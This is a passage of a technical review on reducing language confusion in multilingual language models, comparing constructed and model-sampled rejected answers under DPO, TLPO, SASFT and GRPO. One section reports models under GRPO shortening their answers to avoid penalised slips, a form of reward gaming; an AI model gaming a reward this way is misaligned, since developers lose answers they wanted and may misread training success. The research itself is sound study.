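The Command R slip was 우리 would 안전한 웹사이트만 방문하고. Lee and colleagues print no example of an injected error, so this one is invented. A clean version of the sentence begins 디지털 세상에서 우리는 ("in the digital world we"). A program picks 세상에서 and replaces it with a translation, giving 디지털 in the world 우리는. The phrase keeps its meaning but now reads "digital in the world we", and nothing suggests that the model was unsure at that point.

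| Feature | Real slips | Random injection | Evidence about real slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Where the next token is uncertain | Anywhere | Measured at nine points in one model |
| Length | Part of a word to a whole answer | Mostly single words | Estimated from published rates |
| Meaning | Usually seems to fit | Fits if the word replaces its source, often not if added elsewhere | Inferred from printed examples |
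| Return to the right language | Sometimes never | Always | Seen in examples; supported by token replacement |
| Script | Mostly Latin, also Chinese, Cyrillic and others | English or Chinese, in the Korean set | Measured, mainly in translation |
| Probability | Often the likeliest token | Unknown, probably very low | Measured in Qwen3-8B |

The right-hand column concerns only the slips. The first five properties of injected errors follow from the recipe and need no measurement.

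A model's return to the right language may depend on how much foreign text it has just read. Goncharov and colleagues took 20-word openings of English talks, translated the second half of each into another language, and let Llama-3.2-1B continue. Its text scored between 0.59 and 0.81 on an index of language mixing, compared with 0.02 after English-only openings. Ten foreign words in a row evidently lead a small model to mix languages, but one injected word might not.

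Making injected code-mixing more natural to bilingual readers wouldn't necessarily make it more like model errors. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had language models mix English into other languages. Native speakers found the text more natural when it kept the grammar of the non-English language. In the Korean version of that text, the language changed at 13% of word boundaries, compared with 17% when the models switched at random. Replacing four random words in a 20-word answer with words from another language would change the language at about 34% of boundaries. Fewer switches and better grammar would make the answer more like human code-switching, but model errors can include phrases a bilingual speaker would be unlikely to write, such as 우리 would ("we would").

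The main unknown is how much injected errors differ in probability from the model's real slips. At ordinary positions in Command R's Chinese answers, the nucleus, the set of tokens the model can sample from, held an average of 1.6 tokens. Under the same settings, the model could write a randomly placed foreign word only if that word were in the nucleus, which seems unlikely in most cases.

### How to measure the gap

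A developer could test this before training. The first step is to let the model answer real prompts at the temperature users get, and find the first wrong-language token in each affected answer. At the 3.3% rate that Choo and colleagues observed with English treated as neutral, 10,000 answers would yield about 330 slips. The second step is to run the model over the injected answers and find the first foreign token in each. For both groups, the score is

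$$s=\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x,y_{<c})$$

where $c$ is the position of that token. The scores should come from the model's full distribution at temperature 1, even if the answers came from a different setting. Later tokens would distort the comparison, because the end of a word is easy to predict from its beginning and one English word makes another more likely. The first token may also be only part of a character. Choo and colleagues deal with this by generating three more tokens before they decide which language it belongs to.

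A simple summary is the chance that a randomly chosen slip scores higher than a randomly chosen injected token. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means every slip outscores every injected token. Some gap is inevitable because slips are produced by sampling, which favours probable tokens, and injected tokens are not. The developer should therefore also count how many injected tokens fall inside the nucleus at the sampling settings users get. If almost none do, the rejected responses contain errors that the model would practically never make at those positions.

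A brief search found no study that reports this comparison, though one may exist. Lee and colleagues come closest with their loss measurements. However, they averaged the loss over whole prepared responses, which hides the probability of the foreign words, and they didn't include the models' own slips.

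## What happens when the model would never have written the rejected answer?

Training against such an answer may achieve little, because the model learns to avoid text it would not have produced and keeps making its real errors. It may also do harm, because lowering the probability of an already unlikely response shifts probability to the model's most likely output, which may not be a good answer. Nobody appears to have measured either effect with code-mixed or translated rejections. The studies so far used ordinary preference data, mostly in English, or tiny artificial models, so their findings apply to language training only by analogy.

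### Avoiding errors the model doesn't make

Suppose a model gives an injected word a probability of one in a million at some position. Training that lowers this to zero will prevent one foreign word in every million answers that reach that position. If the model also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of slipping into Chinese there, that error is ten thousand times as common, and the training pair doesn't contain it.

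DPO starts every pair with the same weight, even when the model would never have written the rejected answer. Within a response, its updates are strongest on the least likely tokens. By contrast, the unlikelihood loss that Zan and colleagues used for translation would barely penalize an absurd foreign word.

A rejected answer that is easy to avoid can also cut short what the model learns from the chosen answer. DPO scales the updates for both answers by the same weight, so when that weight shrinks because the foreign word has become much less likely, the update that makes the chosen answer more likely shrinks too.

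Training on injected errors could still help if the model also learns to avoid real ones. According to a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response that is missing from the pool that supplies the pairs. That would rule out any such benefit, but the theorem requires a model that can adjust each response separately, and a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked rephrasings of chosen and rejected responses that were never in the training data. During DPO, the rephrasings of rejected responses lost probability faster than those of chosen ones, so the training did affect similar text. Training against an injected English word may likewise reduce real slips into English, though a rephrasing is probably much closer to its original than a random English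 noun is to the "would" in 우리 would.

### The squeezing effect, step by step

Ren and Sutherland introduced the name "squeezing effect" for what happens to the rest of the probability. They derive it for a simple classifier that ends in softmax, as a language model does. Let $z_i$ be the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. One training step that pushes down token $y$ changes the scores as follows:

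$$z_y \;\to\; z_y - k\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_i \;\to\; z_i + k\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Here $k$ is a positive number that grows with the learning rate. The scores of all the other tokens rise, and the most likely token's score rises most. This happens because softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so a step can make a token less likely by lowering its own score or by enlarging the sum. The sum grows fastest when the highest score rises.

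The snack example shows the result. After "take enough", a model has five tokens to choose from. The Korean word 간식 ("snacks") is the one a program injected, while the Chinese word 零食, which also means "snacks", is a slip the model really makes. One step with $k=1$ gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Before | After pushing down 간식 | After pushing down 零食 |
|---|---|---|---|
| snacks | 50.0% | 57.2% | 66.5% |
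| 零食 | 24.9% | 22.2% | 9.5% |
| food | 20.0% | 17.0% | 19.7% |
| clothes | 5.0% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 간식 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

Training against 간식 lowers its probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the probability of "snacks" rises by 7.2 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from the three tokens that training did not target, including "food", which would also have been a good word. The slip the model actually makes loses only 2.7 points. Training against that slip instead lowers its probability by 15.4 points and barely changes the probability of "food".

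In this example, the squeezing did little damage because the most likely token was right. Suppose "snacks" and 零食 swap probabilities, so that 零食 leads with 50%. The same push against 간식 then makes the other foreign word more likely, raising 零食 to 57.2% and lowering "snacks" from 24.9% to 22.2%. Pushing down 零食 itself would have cut it to 32.9%. This starting point is realistic where models slip, since Zhang and colleagues found a wrong-language token in the lead at 57% of the confusion points they examined in Qwen3-8B. However, random injection will seldom hit one of these points, and elsewhere the most likely token is usually in the right language.

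For their classifier, Ren and Sutherland prove that pushing down one token always makes it less likely and always makes the most likely of the other tokens more likely. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the distribution. If all tokens start out equally likely, the others share the freed probability equally. The more peaked the distribution and the less likely the token being pushed down, the more probability the remaining tokens tend to lose. A foreign word at a random position usually meets both conditions. In a test with 50 classes, they pushed down one with a probability of about 0.00001. The most likely class gained a lot of probability, and three others that had also been fairly likely lost heavily.

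### What the chosen response can prevent

The table shows only the push down on the rejected word, but DPO also pushes up the chosen word. At the first foreign word of an injected answer, the two pushes cancel out for all tokens except the chosen and rejected words, so the direct squeezing effect disappears. Even if 零食 starts as the most likely word at 50%, a paired step with $k=1$ lowers it to 35.0% and raises "snacks" from 24.9% to 47.4%.

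After that word, the preceding text differs, so the cancellation is no longer exact. If a program replaces four words, this affects three of the four foreign words. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) argues that the leftover effects add up over a long response. This is partly a reply to Razin and colleagues' objection that analyzing one step can't capture what DPO does over a whole run.

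Ren tested the idea on a tiny model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Both the good and the bad training sequences were random. Training on the good sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. Training that also pushed down bad sequences of the same length, equally strongly, made the predictions more peaked. Since the data had no pattern to learn, the sharpening must have come from pushing down the bad sequences.

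The effect is probably different for a rejected response that is entirely in English. Its first word may be very unlikely after a Korean prompt, but the pushes cancel at that position. After a few English words, another English word is a likely continuation, so pushing it down is more like pushing down 零食 in the table than 간식. This raises the probability of the most likely alternatives, which are mostly English too. For example, making "snacks" less likely after "take enough" makes "food" more likely. One step on such a pair therefore does little to turn an English sentence back into Korean, and only the combined effect of many pairs could make English as a whole less likely.

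### Measurements in language models

To look for squeezing in real training, Ren and Sutherland used models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and 5,000 preference pairs from each of two English datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. All of these became less likely over the course of DPO.

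To find out where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses more slowly, from −130 to −90.

These likeliest tokens may not form a sensible text together, because each one follows the preceding words of the chosen response, not the other likeliest tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharpening explains why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO. Nguyen and colleagues saw repetition and invented text when they trained all parameters of an audio model against translated transcripts. Their result comes closest to showing squeezing with constructed language errors, but an unsuitable learning rate could have caused the same failure.

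Squeezing was stronger when the models had been through more SFT before DPO. SFT makes predictions more peaked and eventually makes the rejected responses less likely, and both changes encourage squeezing. The usual order of training could therefore be a problem for code-mixed pairs, because SFT on clean Korean answers would make foreign words even less likely just before DPO starts to lower their probability.

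*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same condition for models that work with both images and text. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but often still too much, so the downward push stays disproportionately large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a geometric explanation, in which pushing down rejected responses makes prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. To counter this, it uses an existing training method that steers the parameters towards flatter regions.

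The strength of the effect depends on the model and the data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured how DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data changed the log-probability of chosen responses. It fell by 11.9 in Pythia-410M and by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. The LLaMA-7B result is weak evidence that the model avoids the effect, because the log-probability of its rejected responses fell by only 0.88, so training had hardly changed the model.

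### Teaching the bad answer first

Ren and Sutherland propose a remedy they call counterintuitive. They run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then run DPO as usual. The SFT makes the rejected responses more likely when DPO begins, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. They tested this on a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters. Two language models compared its answers to about 1,000 questions with those of a model trained in the usual way. The table shows the share of comparisons that the new method won.

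| Passes of DPO | Judge: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judge: Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extra training had made the model slightly worse, as one would expect. After DPO it was ahead, though the size of its lead varied by judge. The comparison excluded answers that had degenerated into repetition, the failure the method should reduce. The paper reports only that these answers were less common with the new method.

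Mouiche and Bahi got a less encouraging result with Pythia-410M. The extra SFT was supposed to teach the chosen responses, but they fell by 12.2 with it and by 11.9 without it. It did somewhat protect unrelated responses, which fell by 20.3 instead of 27.6.

With code-mixed pairs, the remedy would mean teaching the model to write code-mixed text. If half of the SFT answers contained foreign words and the model reproduced that proportion exactly, half of its answers would contain them too, compared with roughly 3% for the models that Choo and colleagues tested. DPO would then have to remove the errors that SFT had introduced, and users would see any that remained.

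Ren acknowledges this danger in general terms, asking whether DPO can reliably cancel what the model has learned from the rejected responses. He considers the method generally safe if the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one. A Korean answer with one English word is only slightly worse in content, but the foreign word is what the training is meant to remove. Ren also suggests running SFT on a variety of good answers to flatten the model's predictions before DPO. For language training, that would mean several Korean wordings of each answer. This wouldn't risk teaching foreign words, but the injected ones would remain just as improbable.

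### Weakening the push on unlikely answers

Mouiche and Bahi leave the SFT stage alone and change the DPO loss. They multiply the rejected response's term by a "gate" between 0 and 1:

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(s-\tau)\big)$$

Here $s$ measures how likely the rejected response is under the current model, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$, set to 50, determines how abruptly the gate closes. In one version, $s$ is the average probability per token and $\tau$ is 0.10. In the other, $s$ is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.005. The gate never closes completely. Its lowest possible value is 0.007 with the average and 0.44 with the percentile.

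In Pythia-410M, chosen responses rose by 1.2 or 1.3 with the gate, depending on the version, instead of falling by 11.9 as they did under DPO. Unrelated responses fell by 1.4 or 3.9, compared with 27.6 under DPO. The gap between chosen and rejected responses widened less, by 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.5. Part of the benefit comes from the pair's weight, which shrinks more slowly with the gate, so the model keeps learning from the chosen response for longer. Chosen responses became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Language model judges preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52.0% to 68.7%, but there were only 30 test prompts.

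The gate would often fail to detect the problem in token-injected answers. Suppose a rejected response has 100 tokens, 99 with a log-probability of −1 and one foreign token at −15. The average probability per token is then 0.32, and the gate is fully open. If training pushes the foreign token down to −35, the average only falls to 0.26 and the gate stays open. With eight foreign tokens at −15, the average falls to 0.12 and the gate to 0.73. The version that uses the lowest tenth would not detect any of the eight, because they make up only 8% of the tokens.

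A builder who has recorded where the foreign words are could compute a separate gate for each one. With the threshold of 0.10, this would reduce the push on a foreign token at −15 to less than a hundredth of its original size. That would prevent most of the squeezing, but the model would learn almost nothing about foreign words from the pair.

### Sampled responses and outside data

A response the model sampled itself usually starts with a higher probability than one from another source, so lowering its probability should cause less squeezing. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason DPO tends to work better on responses sampled from the model being trained.

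Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared many training methods on small artificial problems and on English preference data. Methods that sample from the current model or make bad responses less likely tended to beat purely supervised training on fixed data. The two techniques had complementary benefits, and they mattered most when the best responses were unlikely under the original model. When good responses were already likely, supervised training on fixed data could be enough.

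Language confusion is often like that last case. Most models already answer most Korean prompts in Korean, so the good responses are likely even before training. This may be another reason SFT did as well as ORPO in Lee and colleagues' experiments, although OLMo2 at the highest temperature was far from writing clean Korean before training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied what the rejected responses contribute over a whole DPO run. They trained two models with 1.7 and 2.8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and collected the finished models' answers to new prompts. They then computed, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the DPO gradient made those final answers more or less likely.

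For prompts similar to the training data, the push on the chosen responses accounted for nearly all of the model's movement towards its final answers. For prompts from another dataset, the push on the chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers, while the push on the rejected ones moved it away. Later in training, the two effects reversed.

Moving away from the final answers was useful. When Wang and colleagues removed the rejected responses' part of the gradient early in training, the model won fewer comparisons. They conclude that rejected responses at first restrain what the model learns from the chosen ones, and that the one-step account of squeezing is incomplete for DPO. In PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that keep sampling new responses, the downward push opposed the final answers throughout, which may keep the model trying alternatives.

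This is an argument against leaving out the rejected responses at the start to avoid squeezing. But the rejected answers in UltraFeedback are real answers from language models, so it isn't evidence that implausible ones would have the same effect.

### The case that the rejected response hardly matters

If the choice of rejected response makes little difference, neither risk is worth much effort. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* comes close to this position. It finds that the quality of the chosen responses dominates the result and that making the rejected ones worse has a limited effect. Its main theorem describes the distribution that minimises the DPO loss:

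$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities that $y$ appears as the chosen and as the rejected response to prompt $x$, respectively. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its reference probability multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only in text that rarely appears among the chosen ones can therefore lead to similar models. On this view, a model does not necessarily learn more from a rejected answer with twenty foreign words than from one with eight.

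The theorem assumes that chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently. Constructed rejections clearly violate this assumption, since each one is a damaged copy or a translation of the chosen response. The formula is also undefined for the model's own slips, which a developer wants to remove, if they appear in neither set, because the ratio is then zero divided by zero.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT. For each prompt, a reward model ranked five ordinary responses. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation on which the model scored 12.7 before DPO.

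| Pairs | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best response chosen, quality of the rejected one varied | 19.2 to 20.9 | 33.6 to 36.5 |
| Worst response rejected, quality of the chosen one varied | 15.2 to 20.9 | 25.8 to 36.5 |

In a further test, making only the rejected responses worse added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap in quality the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

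This is good evidence about general quality, and it agrees with the finding that SFT on clean Korean answers worked as well as ORPO. But a conversation score would barely change if one answer in thirty contained a foreign word. The rejected responses were also ordinary answers of varying quality, not near-copies of the chosen ones with an error added. The experiments show that it matters little how bad a rejected response is, but they don't show whether the type of error matters.

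One result in the same study favours sampled rejections. When 10% of the data had rejected responses from the model itself, the UltraFeedback score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger gain than any from making the rejected responses worse. With poor chosen responses, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Raising the share to 20% did not improve the score further in either case.

Another theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to support the opposite conclusion. If the chosen responses are fixed, the rejected ones are fresh random samples from the current model and $\beta$ is small, DPO becomes nearly the same as SFT on the chosen responses, with a mild pull towards the reference model. This happens because equal downward pushes on a model's own random samples cancel out on average. In the experiments, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on UltraFeedback and further SFT scored 35.8. On Open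 Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

A developer who wants to stop language confusion, however, would reject only the samples that contain a slip. Most random samples would be clean Korean answers, which there is no reason to reject. When the rejected samples are selected this way, their pushes don't cancel out.

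## Do a model's own mistakes make better rejected answers?

A model's own mistakes probably make better rejected answers, but no study seems to have compared them with constructed ones on language confusion while keeping everything else the same. A model's own mistakes show where it actually goes wrong and which words it produces there, but they are rare, and training on whole answers that contain them has side effects.

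### Correcting the model at the point of the slip

Choo and colleagues at Samsung SDS designed Token-Level Policy Optimization (TLPO) to correct a model's language errors without changing the rest of the answer. The model first answers a training prompt. If the answer has no wrong-language tokens, TLPO discards it. Otherwise, a program finds the confusion point, where the first wrong-language token appears, and looks up the model's 16 most probable tokens at that position.

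The model then continues each of these candidates for three more tokens, because a single character can take up to four, and the program checks whether the result contains text in a wrong language. The model samples the extra tokens, so the program may occasionally flag a harmless candidate because of wrong-language text that comes just after it.

Each candidate $t_i$ receives a reward $R_i$ that depends on whether it led to a wrong language. TLPO turns the rewards into advantages, which are positive for tokens that should become more likely and negative for the others:

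$$A_i=\frac{p_i\,(R_i-\mu)}{Z},\qquad \mu=\frac{\sum_j p_jR_j}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad Z=\sum_j\big|p_j(R_j-\mu)\big|$$

Here $p_i$ is the candidate's probability before the update, $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by probability, and $Z$ makes the absolute values of the advantages add up to one. When there are only two possible rewards, the clean candidates share a total advantage of +0.5 in proportion to their probabilities, and the confused ones share −0.5 in the same way.

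In the earlier snack example, suppose the Chinese word 零食 is the likeliest continuation of "take enough", and that there are only five candidates:

| Candidate | Probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 零食 | 50.0% | −0.499 |
| snacks | 24.9% | +0.250 |
| food | 20.0% | +0.200 |
| clothes | 5.0% | +0.050 |
| 간식 | 0.1% | −0.001 |

Training directs nearly all of the downward push on probability at the foreign word that the model actually writes, and almost none at the Korean word, which only a program would have inserted.

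TLPO then maximises

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $\rho_i$ is the candidate's current probability divided by its probability before the update. The clip removes any incentive to move a probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the intended direction in one update. $D_i$ grows as the model moves away from its state before TLPO, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty.

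Because the advantages add up to zero, the first step changes each candidate's score in proportion to its advantage and has no direct effect on the scores of other tokens. This avoids the squeezing effect at that position. Choo and colleagues weight the advantages by probability to preserve the balance between acceptable words, but the weighting slightly favours the word that was already ahead. Equal increases in score would leave the ratio of "snacks" to "food" unchanged.

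### What it achieved

Choo and colleagues tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, each separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They trained the SFT baseline on the answers in Bactrian-X, a multilingual instruction dataset. For DPO and ORPO, each model generated 16 answers to every Bactrian-X prompt, and the researchers paired a clean answer with a confused one. TLPO, like DPO and ORPO, used only the dataset's prompts.

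The table shows averages over the 16 combinations of model and language, with English counted as neutral. RPR is the share of responses with no wrong-language words. Accuracy is the average score on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Training | Good answers | Bad answers | RPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.7% | 58.4% |
| SFT | From the dataset | None | 99.1% | 50.7% |
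| DPO | Sampled | Sampled | 98.3% | 55.9% |
| ORPO | Sampled | Sampled | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| TLPO | Candidate tokens | Candidate tokens | 99.2% | 58.1% |

SFT removed foreign words as well as TLPO did but lowered accuracy by almost eight points. Lee and colleagues saw no such loss after SFT on Korean answers, though they tested only multiple-choice questions. Some of the loss may come from a change in how the models lay out their answers. After SFT, Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.3% to 24.7%, while its score on the harder MATH problems rose from 21.2% to 38.9%. Lost knowledge alone seems unlikely to explain both changes.

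Training on sampled rejections also lowered accuracy, but most of the loss comes from one case. Qwen3-8B, tuned for Japanese, fell from 67.8% to 34.4% with DPO and to 37.2% with ORPO. Without this case, average accuracy is 57.7% before training, 57.4% after either DPO or TLPO, and 56.3% after ORPO. These results suggest that DPO on sampled pairs usually reduces accuracy only slightly but can reduce it severely. A developer who checked only the language of the answers would not notice, because in the failed case RPR rose from 98.3% to 99.2% while the score for following instructions in Japanese fell from 62.1% to 2.2%.

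DPO also worked very well in some cases, which the averages don't show. Llama wrote clean Korean in 91.0% of its responses before training and in 99.3% after DPO, slightly more than after TLPO. DPO lowered Llama's accuracy by about one point in this case. In Gemma, however, DPO raised the average RPR only from 95.6% to 96.2%. TLPO also lowered Llama's accuracy, by 2.6 points, when the model was tuned for Arabic.

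DPO may have made the remaining errors worse. It roughly halved the share of responses containing wrong-language words, from 3.3% to 1.7%, but the share of wrong-language words across all responses rose from 0.08% to 0.28%. If responses are about equally long, wrong-language words made up around 2% of an affected response before DPO, 17% after DPO, and 2% after TLPO.

This fits the earlier prediction that DPO makes a model less likely to return to the right language after a stray word. TLPO leaves the text after the slip alone. But SFT, which uses no rejected text, also raised the figure, to about 9%. Perhaps short slips are easier to remove, so most of the remaining ones are long.

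In a further experiment on Llama in Korean, Choo and colleagues varied how TLPO chose and weighted the candidates. RPR stayed above 99% in every version, but accuracy varied. With four candidates instead of 16, accuracy fell 4.4 points below the untrained model's, and with eight it fell 2.6 points below. Picking the most likely candidates preserved accuracy better than sampling them at random. Training at the confusion point therefore seems to be enough to fix the language, while the choice of candidates determines how much else about the model changes.

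The method depends on a program that recognises foreign words. A manual check of 10,937 detected words found only nine false alarms. Choo and colleagues consider missed errors practically impossible because the program identifies foreign words by their script. But some languages share a script, so a Chinese word in a Japanese answer would probably go undetected if all its characters also occur in Japanese.

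### Shorter answers as a way out

Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards them relative to one another. Clean answers received +1 and confused ones −1. Llama's and Ministral's answers became much shorter as soon as training began. Gemma's shrank to about three quarters of their original length, and only Qwen's stayed the same length. The answers probably shrank because a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain a slip. The researchers left GRPO out of their main comparison because of this shortening.

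The same bias should affect pairs of sampled answers. If a model writes 100-word and 300-word answers equally often, and every word has the same small chance of being foreign, the long answers are three times as likely to contain a slip. The rejected responses then average 250 words and the chosen ones about 200. A model could learn from these pairs that shorter is better, just as it could from a constructed rejection with extra words inserted. Pairing each rejected answer with a clean one of similar length would avoid this, and should often be possible with up to 15 clean answers to choose from.

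### What the baselines don't test

In the TLPO paper's results table, Choo and colleagues credit the ORPO baseline to Lee and colleagues, who had used ORPO against language confusion, but the two studies trained on different kinds of pairs. Lee and colleagues used English versions of the chosen responses as the rejected ones, whereas Choo and colleagues sampled both responses from the model. ORPO's weak result in the TLPO paper is therefore not evidence for or against constructed rejections.

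ORPO clearly beat DPO in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, but DPO did better here. The source of the chosen responses could explain the difference. ORPO is mostly SFT on the chosen response, which can teach the model a lot if that response is a good Korean answer from a dataset. The model has little to learn from a response it wrote itself, because it already writes clean answers 97% of the time. DPO relies more on the rejected response, which in this case contained a real error. Different training settings could also be responsible.

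The comparison lacks a useful baseline, SFT on the clean answers that the model sampled. This would show how much the rejected responses contributed to DPO's result, and how much of SFT's loss of accuracy came from imitating a dataset. Oh and colleagues also sampled their pairs, and explicitly asked the model for the right language when it didn't produce it unprompted.

### Too few mistakes to learn from

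The best argument for constructing rejected answers is still that models' own slips are rare. The low slip rates in *Qwen-Scope* come from *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which tested a method of the same name on five models. Deng and colleagues measured how often each model slipped into Chinese, Russian or Korean after ordinary SFT on datasets of two sizes. The rate was below 1% in 27 of the 30 cases, and the highest was 3.45%, for Gemma-2-2B slipping into Korean. Typical rates may be lower still, because they had replaced some of the prompt languages from an earlier test to get more slips.

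Even with 16 sampled answers per prompt, most prompts would not yield a pair. At the rates that *Qwen-Scope* reports for Qwen3-8B, 0.96% for Chinese and 0.16% for Russian, about 14% of prompts would yield at least one answer with stray Chinese and 2.5% at least one with stray Russian. These estimates assume that the errors are spread evenly over the prompts. If they cluster on a few difficult ones, fewer prompts will yield a pair.

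Scarcity is a particular problem for GRPO, which calculates an answer's advantage from the rewards in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in mathematics, where a model may solve an easy training problem every time. It would usually happen with a reward for answering in the right language. If 0.96% of answers contain stray Chinese, only about 7% of groups of eight would include such an answer.

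Any method that trains on a model's current mistakes gets fewer of them as the model improves. But TLPO shows that a small number can be enough. It sampled one answer for each of about 65,000 prompts. If slips were as common there as in the tests, that produced only around 2,000 per model and language, and the number would have fallen as training progressed. The models still ended up with an RPR of 99.2%. Training took six to ten hours on eight H100 processors, which a company can easily afford. The case for constructing wrong answers is therefore strongest when a slip is very rare, or when a developer has good text in two languages but little computing power.

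### Penalising a language without a bad answer

SASFT avoids the shortage by not using rejected responses. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond mainly to a single language. To find those for Chinese, for example, Deng and colleagues subtracted each feature's average activity on other languages from its average on Chinese text, and took the features with the largest difference.

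They found that the Chinese feature became more active over the last few tokens before a slip into Chinese. Subtracting it from the model's activity just before the slip reduced the number of slips, while subtracting the English feature made little difference. SASFT builds this correction into training by adding a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\max\big(0,\;f_s-\alpha\big)\right]$$

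Here $f_s$ is the raw value of a feature for the unwanted language while the model processes text in another language, $\alpha$ is a typical value measured in advance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The model learns to keep the values of Chinese features low in an Arabic answer without training on Arabic answers that contain Chinese.

Deng and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One adds GRPO after SFT, with a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. The other adds a simpler penalty to SFT, which is the total probability the model gives to tokens of the unwanted language, averaged over positions in the answer. This penalty doesn't need a bad answer either, and it pushes hardest on the foreign tokens the model is most likely to write.

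The table gives the percentage of responses with any text in the unwanted language. The first column averages all 30 cases, and the others are for Qwen3-8B with the larger dataset.

| Training | All cases | Chinese | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| SFT with probability penalty | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
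| SASFT | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

SASFT had the lowest rate of slips in 28 of the 30 cases and more than halved the rate in 23. The smallest differences mean little, because a rate of 0.07% is only about 20 of roughly 28,000 responses. GRPO, the only method here that learned from the model's own slips, helped least on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, it more than halved slips into Chinese in one case but raised slips into Korean from 0.37% to 0.95% in another.

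The scarcity of wrong-language errors is a plausible reason for GRPO's poor results. The reward may be another, because it also falls when an answer contains a harmless English abbreviation. Such abbreviations create reward differences in many more groups than stray Chinese words do, so they could easily have dominated what the model learned.

The side effects of SASFT were mixed but mostly small. Compared with SFT alone, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a test of everyday reasoning by 2.9 points and raised its score on a programming test by 2.4. The probability penalty lowered the score on the same reasoning test by eight points. The main practical obstacle to using SASFT is that someone must first train a sparse autoencoder for the model.

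### Making the model fail on purpose

*Qwen-Scope* describes a way to get a rare failure without waiting for it or writing it by hand. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it produces the failure itself. They used this method against endless repetition and did not test it on language errors.

They first looked for features that become more active as a model gets stuck in a loop, by comparing the first and last occurrences of a repeated token. Amplifying these features made the model repeat itself, and suppressing them reduced the repetition. But the same features were also active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as restating a question at a user's request. A penalty like the one in SASFT might therefore have damaged useful behaviour, so they used the features to create bad answers instead.

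For each prompt, the model writes all but one of the answers in a group normally. For the last one, a program adds the repetition feature to the model's activity at every step:

$$h'=h+\alpha d$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state, $d$ is the direction of the feature and $\alpha$ is now the strength of the push. A reward model scores all the answers, and training continues with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

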